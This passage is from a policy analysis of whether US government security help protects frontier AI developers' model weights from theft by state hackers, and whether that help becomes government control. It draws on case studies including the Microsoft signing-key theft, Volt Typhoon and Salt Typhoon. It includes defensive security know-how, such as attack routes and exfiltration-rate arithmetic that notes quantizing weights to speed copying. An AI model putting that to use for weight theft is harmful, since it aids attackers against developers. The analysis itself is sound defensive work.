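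This step of the argument would be stronger if it rested on what the government learns about a developer rather than on the developer's dependence on government help. Suppose a government red team finds that a contractor's password is enough to reach a developer's weights. The developer can do without the team's help, but officials now have information that would help them justify an order restricting the model. The 2015 sharing act's limits on regulatory use probably wouldn't cover everything a red team sees, and much of what model testers learn has nothing to do with cyber threats. The June letter is the closest thing to a real example, although its link to voluntary testing is unproven.

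The third step has the least support. In 2026 the government got what it wanted from developers through export law, procurement law and requests backed by the threat of both, so it did not need leverage from security help. A developer that refused help would still be subject to these laws, although it could avoid procurement law by not selling to the government.

The events of June also ran opposite to the slippery slope from voluntary cooperation to compulsion. The order came first, and Anthropic later committed to cooperate as part of the terms for lifting it.

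However, it is not quite certain that the government held all these powers. If a court had agreed that remote access to a model is not an export, the June letter would have been unlawful. Because the department withdrew the controls, a court is now less likely ever to decide the question. When officials are unsure of their legal power, a company's willingness to cooperate matters more, and a developer that values its relationship with an agency may be reluctant to sue. Anthropic did sue over the supply-chain designation, but it complied with the export order and negotiated. The threatened penalties and the pressure to restore its products are enough to explain that response.

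Refusing help may make government control more likely, because weaker security makes theft easier, and officials who expect a theft have a stronger case for restricting the model or guarding it themselves. A developer worried about its independence therefore has more reason to negotiate the terms of help than to refuse it. A separate written agreement, with no payment and no connection to sales, might survive if an agency ended the developer's contracts under Memorandum 11. The agreement could also limit what the agency may do with anything it learns. Such an agreement is possible with CISA and the FBI, but not for NSA's contractor services, which require a link to the Defense Department.

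## Cases and trials in which the effect of government help can be seen

Government help improves a company's security if it prevents an intrusion, reveals one sooner or gets the intruder out faster than the company would have managed alone. Suppose the FBI warns a developer in March about an intruder who arrived in January. The warning saved a month if the developer's staff would otherwise have noticed the intruder in April, but it may have prevented the theft of the model weights if they would never have noticed. The records would look the same in both cases, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the warning.

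### Why the effect is hard to measure

Much of the evidence is kept secret. An intelligence agency that learns of an attack from an intercepted message rarely explains how it knew, and companies have little reason to announce that an attack on them nearly succeeded. The cases that become public are mostly successes, publicized by agencies seeking money from Congress or security vendors seeking customers. Prevented attacks are the hardest to count, because a blocked connection might not have led to a break-in.

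Comparing companies that get help with companies that don't can be misleading too. The FBI tends to call companies that hackers have already entered, so the companies it helps may look less secure than the rest. Researchers would also have to search both groups equally hard for intruders, because a company that never looks will report none.

This problem is worse when few companies take part. Suppose state hackers get into one in ten defense contractors each year. If 17 contractors received help that had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance that none of them suffered an intrusion that year, and an agency could easily mistake that for success. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so a trial that only counted break-ins at these companies would show almost nothing about whether the help worked.

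It is easier to check whether an agency's information was new to the company that received it than whether it stopped an attacker. New information didn't necessarily stop anyone, but information the company already had can't have made much difference. An outside evaluation of an early program for defense contractors came closer to measuring whether the information was new than the audits of CISA's indicator feed did.

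### The 2011 contractor pilot

In 2011 the Defense Department tried using NSA's secret signatures to protect a small group of contractors. A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware or a known method of attack. NSA gave its signatures either to the contractors or to the internet providers that carried their traffic, such as AT&T and Verizon, and the recipients used them to detect and block attacks.

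The department asked Carnegie Mellon University for an independent assessment. Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, summarized two of its conclusions at the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012). He said the assessment found that NSA had provided few signatures the companies did not already know, and that in many cases the companies had detected advanced attacks with their own methods, which did not rely on signatures and which NSA probably did not know about. Levin did not say how many detections had depended on signatures that were new to the companies.

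General Keith Alexander, who ran both NSA and Cyber Command, replied that the assessment came early in the pilot and that the exchange had improved since. He added that the government and industry each see attacks that the other misses. This is a reasonable defense of the idea of an exchange, but he offered no later measurement to counter the assessment.

Other officials were more enthusiastic. The U.S. Air Force's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* reported in August 2011 that the pilot had supplied hundreds of new signatures and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), the department's chief information officer called its wider cybersecurity program for contractors a "critical success". The Air Force's figures do not necessarily contradict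 Carnegie Mellon's assessment. Hundreds of new signatures could be a small share of the total, and signatures the companies already had could have blocked many of the intrusions.

The contractors' behavior doesn't clearly show whether they valued the help. Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) reports that five of the 17 companies withdrew during the pilot and one of the internet providers withdrew at the end. The companies had to pay the providers to scan their traffic, so the five may have found the signatures useful but not worth the price. Federal News Network's *DoD ready to meet pent up demand for cyber threat sharing program* reports that more than 250 other companies had asked to join the department's sharing program, which had a limit of 36.

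With so many companies waiting, officials could have chosen new members by lottery and compared them with the applicants who lost. Intrusions would probably still have been too rare to establish whether membership prevented them. But investigators could have searched both groups' networks for hackers already inside and compared how long each group had taken to notice them.

The assessment is the best available evidence about what secret signatures add for a company that already has good defenses, and it suggests that they add little, at least in a program's first months. It does not settle the value of a tailored warning. Alexander gave an example of one at the same hearing. NSA had seen, on networks abroad where the contractor could not have looked, a foreign hacker trying to take about three gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. Somebody then had to contact the contractor and tell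 it to stop the theft. Alexander compared this to sending a letter during an attack that moves at network speed. He did not say whether the warning arrived in time.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A signing key is a secret that a cloud company uses to mark tokens, the digital passes that let users into their accounts, as genuine, so anyone who has the key can forge them. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too.

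The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft and the agencies cooperated with it.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 15 | Hackers enter the first mailboxes, as far as the surviving logs show |
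| June 15 | The State Department notices unusual access to its email |
| June 16 | State contacts Microsoft |
| June 21 | The government obtains a copy of a server the hackers had rented |
| June 23 | Microsoft tells the Commerce Department that it is a victim too |
| June 26 | Microsoft realizes that the hackers are using its own key |
| June 24 to 27 | Microsoft shuts the hackers out |

The last two rows overlap because the board's report gives June 24 for the fix in one place and June 27 in another. The later date fits better with Microsoft's discovery on June 26. The repair took between eight and 11 days from State's first contact.

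The State Department noticed the hackers without secret intelligence. It had paid for a premium version of Microsoft's service that logged each time someone opened an email, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to raise an alarm when an unfamiliar application did so. The rule had produced false alarms before, and these alerts could also have been innocent, but the analysts investigated them. A bank with the same logs and equally careful staff could have discovered the hackers too.

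Microsoft could probably have prevented the intrusion by itself. It had stopped replacing its old consumer keys in 2021, after a replacement caused a major outage, and had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". The government's warning still helped a great deal, because Microsoft had missed the hackers for a month and might have kept missing them.

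Only Microsoft could disable the key, which was the main repair. This seems to have worked, because the hackers almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes.

The government contributed more to the investigation. CISA already had staff at State, who were looking for intruders at the department's request and could start collecting data at once. State found another compromised account through the copy of the hackers' server. Microsoft could have asked a court for the server's contents itself, but probably would not have received them within five days. CISA also simulated the email theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the premium log. Other customers then knew where to look, but many could not check for earlier thefts because they had never paid for the log.

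The FBI helped find and warn the owners of personal accounts whose email had been read. Some of them did not know this, even though Microsoft had tried to tell them. The FBI's work mainly helped the victims rather than Microsoft, which was slow to accept help for itself. Microsoft was reluctant to share data with CISA until it was surer of the cause, and briefed the agency in detail only after CISA contacted it.

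For an AI developer, the most worrying part is the theft of the key. Microsoft considered 46 explanations, but by the time of the board's report it still did not know how or when the hackers got the key. A customer that was watching for intrusions detected the hackers when they used the key against it. Someone running stolen model weights in their own data center would leave no such clue.

### Volt Typhoon at a small utility

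Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who enter the networks of American power companies, water suppliers and other critical infrastructure. US agencies believe the group is preparing to cause disruption if there is a conflict. China denies this. Nobody knows how many victims there are. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* cites a warning from US agencies that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

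It is unclear who discovered the campaign. Microsoft exposed it in May 2023, according to Candid.Technology's *Case study reveals Chinese hackers spent over 300 days in US electricity*, and American agencies published their own advisory at the same time. The campaign has no official review comparable to the one on Microsoft's key, but there is a detailed account of one victim, the utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts.

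Hackers had been in the Littleton utility's network since at least February 2023. On a Friday in November, the FBI called to say that the utility was one of about 200 victims. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller asked Nick Lawler, one of the utility's managers, to click on a link sent to his personal email. Lawler reasonably suspected a scam. He called the local FBI office to check, but was not convinced until agents from the FBI and CISA arrived on Monday.

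The phone call led the utility to the hackers because it told one particular company that someone was inside its network. The public advisory in May had evidently not led to their discovery. Littleton had also begun installing sensors through a program that the Department of Energy helped fund. The sensors had been in place for only a month or two, and the supplier, Dragos, had not finished setting them up. After the call, Dragos sped up the work and found the hackers moving between machines near the systems that control the utility's equipment.

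The finished sensors might have exposed the hackers even without the FBI, in which case its call may have helped Littleton find them only a few weeks sooner. If the sensors would have missed them, the call may have sped up their discovery by years, judging by how long the group stayed elsewhere. Dragos says its own product played a crucial part in the response, which may well be right, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

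The repair began slowly, partly because Homeland Security officials wanted to keep watching the hackers to learn their methods. This left the network exposed for about another month. The delay may have helped other victims, but Littleton bore the risk. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and separated its most important systems from each other. Lawler said that such a small utility did not have the staff to do this alone. CISA later tested the new network for weaknesses.

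The utility could have closed some of the gaps earlier without government help. A contractor had failed to finish updating a firewall, some important passwords had not been changed for a long time, and anyone with an administrator's login could reach the whole network. CISA (2024) and its partners advised companies threatened by Volt Typhoon to start by updating their software, using phishing-resistant logins and keeping good logs, all of which a frontier developer should already be doing.

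The hackers took information about how the utility operates its equipment and how its grid is laid out, but no sensitive customer data. Littleton could change its network to make what they had learned about it less useful.

### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into American telephone companies and took records of who had called whom. It also listened to the calls of a smaller number of people, many of them in government or politics. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine hacked companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and officials thought the campaign had been going on for one to two years.

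Government investigators appear to have found an important part of the campaign before the companies did. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that her staff had earlier noticed the same hackers in federal networks, without knowing how large the campaign was. Their findings helped law enforcement get access to servers the hackers had rented, which led investigators to the telephone companies. The FBI and CISA said they then notified the victims and offered technical help. These accounts come from the agencies claiming credit, but they describe a plausible chain of evidence that no single telephone company could have put together.

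Removing the hackers was slow. The FBI had been investigating since around early summer 2024, but in December officials could not predict when the hackers would be gone. At the end of that month, AT&T and Verizon said they had contained the intrusions. The companies did most of the work themselves, since they run the equipment, and large telephone networks contain a lot of old equipment.

In November 2024, T-Mobile reported that hackers had tried to enter its network through another company's, and that its own staff had noticed them, cut the connection and kept them away from customers' data. The company could not be sure that the hackers belonged to Salt Typhoon. If they did, the case suggests that a company with good monitoring could stop the group without waiting for a government warning, although T-Mobile already knew about the group's attacks from the news.

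The companies could also have made the hackers' work harder. In an August 2025 advisory, American and allied agencies said that the hackers had succeeded in exploiting publicly known flaws and that the agencies had not seen them use secret ones. A White House official described one administrator account that gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. An independent review could have checked when each company received its warning and what it already knew. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much time the government saved the companies.

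### What carries over to an AI developer

In all three cases the warning came from outside the company and arrived after the hackers had taken something valuable.

| | Microsoft | Littleton | Telephone companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An alert from a customer | A call from the FBI | Notices from the FBI and CISA |
| Time the hackers had before it | At least a month | About nine months | Possibly a year or more |
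| Government help with the repair | Evidence and notifying victims | Investigation and a new network design | Technical advice |
| Time from warning to removal | 8 to 11 days | At least a month | Probably months |
| Already taken | About 60,000 emails from State alone | Operating procedures and grid layouts | Call records and some conversations |

A developer with a skilled security team would gain much less than Littleton did from help with repairs, because it can design its own network and hire investigators. It would probably also recognize most of the signatures in a shared list, as the contractors in the 2011 pilot did.

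Even highly skilled companies can need outside warnings. Microsoft employs some of the best security researchers in the world, but it learned about the hackers from a customer, the State Department. A company's staff watch the places where they expect trouble, and Microsoft did not expect anyone else to be signing tokens with its key. An agency that sees the hackers' rented servers or reads their messages can notice an attack that the company is not looking for. The case also suggests that developers should give customers detailed logs, since a customer may spot misuse that the developer has missed.

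The delays are much more serious for model weights than for email or call records. Shutting spies out of an email system after a month still protects later emails, but a thief needs to copy a model only once. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could have copied a one-terabyte model more than twice in the time Volt Typhoon was in Littleton's network before the FBI called.

A warning can save the weights only if it arrives before the theft is finished. Even a delay as short as the weekend Lawler spent wondering whether the FBI agent was real could matter. Between Friday and Monday, the slow thief would have taken about 3 percent of the model, while a thief with an unrestricted fast connection would have taken all of it within an hour. Limits on outgoing data therefore make government warnings more valuable by giving an agency time to notice the theft and the developer time to check that the caller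 is genuine.

If officials asked a developer to let an intruder stay in its network for a month, as they did at Littleton, the developer could first move its model weights out of reach or replace them with a worthless file. If it could do neither without alerting the intruder, it should cut off the intruder's access at once, even though the agencies would learn less about other targets.

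## How far help can protect model weights from a leading state

Government help can affect many of the ways a thief might reach an AI developer's weights, but only the developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. Whether a warning can arrive in time depends largely on that limit.

### Which routes each kind of help affects

RAND sorted its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. The table matches each category with the help most likely to work against it, and gives an example of an attack that could succeed despite that help. The matches are judgments based on how each service works, because nobody has measured how well the help works against each category.

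| Category of attack | Most useful help | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Scans, warnings | A flaw that only the attacker knows about |
| Stealing or guessing logins | Warnings, sensors | A stolen login used at normal hours |
| Breaking the login system itself | Warnings | A hidden weakness in a trusted product |
| Going around the main defenses | Red teams | A forgotten copy that the team did not find |
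| Attacks specific to AI | Warnings | An unknown flaw in the software that runs the model |
| Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping | Red teams | A method years ahead of public knowledge |
| Physical entry | Red teams, advice on data centers | An armed attack |
| Suppliers | Warnings | A chip altered in the factory |
| People | Vetting, warnings | An engineer who takes a bribe after passing the checks |

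Warnings could help in every category, since an intelligence agency might learn of any kind of plan, but only if it learns of the particular plan in time. Scanning covers the least, because careless settings and known flaws account for only about three of the 38 routes, and a leading state has many others available.

A red team can try routes in almost every category. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. A red team could leave one on an engineer's desk to see whether anyone plugs it in, which a scan from the internet could never test. But a red team only shows that an attack works, and the developer still has to fix the problem.

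Vetting mostly affects one of the five routes that involve people, the one in which a foreign intelligence service gets its own candidate hired. It may also reveal debts or family ties that would make an employee easier to bribe or threaten.

Sensors may catch the theft itself, however the thief got in, but they won't detect an employee who walks out with a hard drive.

RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible some advanced methods are, including side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. This disagreement makes it hard to say how much all this help would reduce the risk from a leading state.

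### What the developer has to supply

A developer that accepted every kind of help would still need fewer copies of its weights, hardware that keeps them encrypted while the model runs, a trusted supply chain, and strict limits on outgoing data. Agencies can advise on all four but cannot put them in place from outside.

Every extra copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. RAND treats gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. Only the developer can find all the copies and decide which teams will do without one. It must also decide how many people may use the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

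Encrypting stored weights is easy, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the server's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

In their March 2026 draft of an SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and vendors do not claim that commercial designs withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to tell chip makers what they need during design, years before delivery, because nobody can add the missing features to a finished chip.

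A trusted supply chain matters because someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every protection that depends on that chip. At SL5, RAND would accept hardware and software only from the developer or an extremely reliable source. An agency can warn a developer about a bad supplier, but the developer then has to find a better one, and few companies make chips that can train frontier models.

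For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked areas of work by importance. They put sharing information about threats and incidents second, confidential computing fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for weights eighth. But they were ranking work on AI security in general, including defenses against attacks that use AI, so the ranking does not mean that sharing information would prevent weight theft better than secure hardware would.

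Their top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. Only a government can carry out such a strategy, and it can do so without access to a developer's network.

### How long a thief needs

Suppose a developer's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy them is that size divided by the speed at which data can leave. The illustrative figures below assume that the thief uses the whole connection without a break. A real frontier model may be larger.

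| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Share copied after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours | All |
| 10 megabits a second | About 9 days | All |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days | 32 percent |
| 0.1 megabits a second | About 2.5 years | 3 percent |

If the FBI warns a developer 30 days after a thief starts copying its weights, and the developer limits outgoing data to 100 megabits a second, the thief already had the whole file on the first day. At 1 megabit a second, the thief has only about a third of the file, which nobody can run, and the developer can still cut off the rest. In this example, the warning therefore saves the weights only if the developer had already limited outgoing data to about 3 megabits a second or less. Protecting the weights from an intruder who stayed for nine months, as Volt Typhoon did in Littleton, would require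 a limit of about a third of a megabit a second.

The limit has to apply to the combined output of every data center that holds the weights. If ten data centers each let out 1 megabit a second, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in about nine days. A thief could also shrink the file by rounding the weights, which makes the model somewhat worse. At a quarter of the original size, the copy would take 23 days instead of 93, and the FBI's call would come a week too late. Shrinking the file requires running software on servers with access to the weights, so it helps if those servers run only approved programs.

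A limit of 1 megabit a second would make it hard to sell access to the model. At about four bytes per token, it allows about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to serve roughly 600 customers at 50 tokens a second each, but a popular chatbot has millions of customers. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

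Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this problem by designing SL5 for models that a developer uses internally, mainly to automate its own research. Their design has no connection to outside networks. The weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of the internal network, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The draft does not specify a rate, but it advises developers to save bandwidth by, for example, deleting the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answer.

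This would still be burdensome, because enclaves in different buildings could not connect directly and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

A limit on outgoing data would do little to protect training methods, because code files are small. At 1 megabit a second, a thousand lines of code would take about a third of a second to send.

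### Voluntary help compared with binding standards

Because the developer has to make these changes itself, it matters whether developers would make them without being forced to. Mitch and colleagues rated four approaches to this problem:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
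| Security conditions for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

They based the ratings on interviews, published literature and US compliance regimes, which they count as seven but list as eight. These include the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health data. They found that a regime works less well if its leadership, requirements, checks or penalties are weak. Voluntary collaboration has neither checks nor penalties, so if a red team finds a way to reach the weights, nobody verifies that the developer has closed it.

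The ratings are expert judgments about the designs of the three compliance schemes. Nobody has tried the schemes on frontier developers and compared how often thieves succeeded. The "Low" rating for security also applies to the industry as a whole, including firms that take no help. A developer that accepted all the help offered and acted on it could be more secure than one that did only what a regulator required.

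In the government-enforced version, Mitch and colleagues aim the toughest standards, labelled "High", at roughly SL3 and SL4 and apply them to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Penalties for critical violations would start at $10 million, and the regulator could suspend training. Because the standards stop short of SL5, a developer could comply fully and still lose its weights to an operation that a leading state had made a top priority.

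NSA or CISA staff could still help under mandatory standards by carrying out the required penetration tests, much as they now do for companies that volunteer. The main difference is that the regulator could order the developer to fix the weaknesses the staff found.

### A national sprint towards SL5

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed in 2025 that the White House coordinate a national effort to make SL5 possible within two to three years. Nevo was the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weights. The proposal covers five areas:

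| Area | What it asks of government | Custody or authority needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Code audits by NSA and CISA, and research on safer code by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency | Neither, if developers invite the auditors |
| Hardware | Research money, access to anti-tamper technology, a map of the supply chain | Mostly neither, though oversight of foreign parts might need authority |
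| Staff | Screening procedures, advice on access, protection for key people | Possibly authority, because employment law might have to change |
| Buildings | A small prototype, then full-scale SL5 data centers | Probably custody |
| Operations | Threat intelligence, and attacks every three months by NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Authority, if the government can order repairs |

In the simulated attacks, the teams would use secret software flaws, break into buildings and try to trick employees. Nevo also wants the exercises to include "mandating rapid remediation" of critical problems. Without that requirement, the simulated attacks would be a more aggressive version of the red-team exercises in the June memorandum, which developers can decline.

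The data centers are the part of the proposal most likely to give the government custody of the weights. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks nobody is likely to build them without government support. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. A developer might keep custody if it ran its own servers there and held the keys, but the proposal does not guarantee this. The government could also provide funding without owning the data centers, by lending a developer the money or paying for part of a private building.

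Nevo presents the sprint as a way to keep options open. The government and industry would develop the tools now and could decide later whether to require them, reward their use or leave them voluntary. Most of the sprint could therefore go ahead as voluntary help, and a developer could accept better code audits without moving into a government building.

The proposal also argues that developers will not do enough on their own, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. If a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, the flaw would not affect the company's peacetime profits.

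Developers' published commitments in 2025 gave this argument some support. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures, even for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Either company may do more than it promised or may have strengthened its policy since.

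In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions, but say this does not mean that the two endorse it. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to.

### Whether SL5 turns help into control

Critics of the distinction between help and control can argue that help amounts to control at SL5. The task force wants SL5 to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this, and that it would probably require help from the national security community. If agencies have to vet the staff, approve the buildings, supply the equipment and test the defenses, the developer may have little control over the weights it owns.

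Whether this is right depends on who would run each control. The table goes through the main ones in the SL5 draft.

| Control | Who could own and operate it | What government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated enclaves that run only approved code | Developer | Advice and testing |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Developer | Advice on how long foreign spies tend to go unnoticed |
| Two people to approve work on the weights | Developer | Advice |
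| Chips that protect weights in use | Developer, once chip makers build them | Research money and anti-tamper technology |
| Encrypted links between sites | Developer, with commercial devices | NSA-certified devices |
| Shielded buildings | Developer | Inspection and accreditation |
| Staff vetting | Developer, up to a point | Records and intelligence that companies cannot get |
| Trusted supply chain | Developer and its suppliers | Warnings, and access to the government's approved chip makers |

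A company could own and operate the first three controls with only advice. Those controls also slow a thief down the most, so the objection fails for a large part of SL5.

The value of government help with equipment and buildings is less clear. For links between sites, the draft specifies two commercial encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. NSA-certified devices meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. A developer that used NSA-certified devices should check who would create and hold the keys. The links would pose limited risk to the weights in any case, because staff would carry complete copies between sites on encrypted drives instead.

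The draft bases its building requirements on the government's rules for rooms that hold top secret intelligence, and lets the developer's own security chief certify the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether self-certification means much. Accreditation by an agency would give outsiders more confidence and show the agency how the building works. It would give the agency authority only if a law or contract made accreditation compulsory.

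The objection is strongest for staff vetting. The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. It requires long disclosure forms from everyone and interviews with references for people in the top two levels. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can come to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is enough against a leading state, because a company cannot check candidates against secret intelligence.

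If government clearances replaced the company's own levels, the government could gain custody of the weights, not just influence. The draft requires two people with the highest level to be present in any room where the weights are. If the agency that granted the clearances withdrew too many of them, the developer could not enter its own server rooms. That would count as custody even if the agency never had a copy of the weights. The lighter check that Mitch and colleagues suggest avoids this because the developer would still make the decision.

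The objection is also stronger for training methods than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for methods to include government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without the government. An agency that helped set and enforce such rules would affect researchers' daily lives far more than one that advised on securing a server room.

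The SL5 draft is limited evidence that companies could stay in charge. People from the AI companies helped write it and had an interest in a design that left the companies in control, although a former head of cybersecurity at NSA also contributed. It is a first version, it covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and nobody has built the system it describes.

Special chips and shielded buildings take years to build, so a developer that has not started on them cannot reach SL5 within six months. Nevo suggests that a prototype government facility could house models that are found only after training to need SL5. For a developer that had made no preparations, that facility might be the only safe place for its weights.
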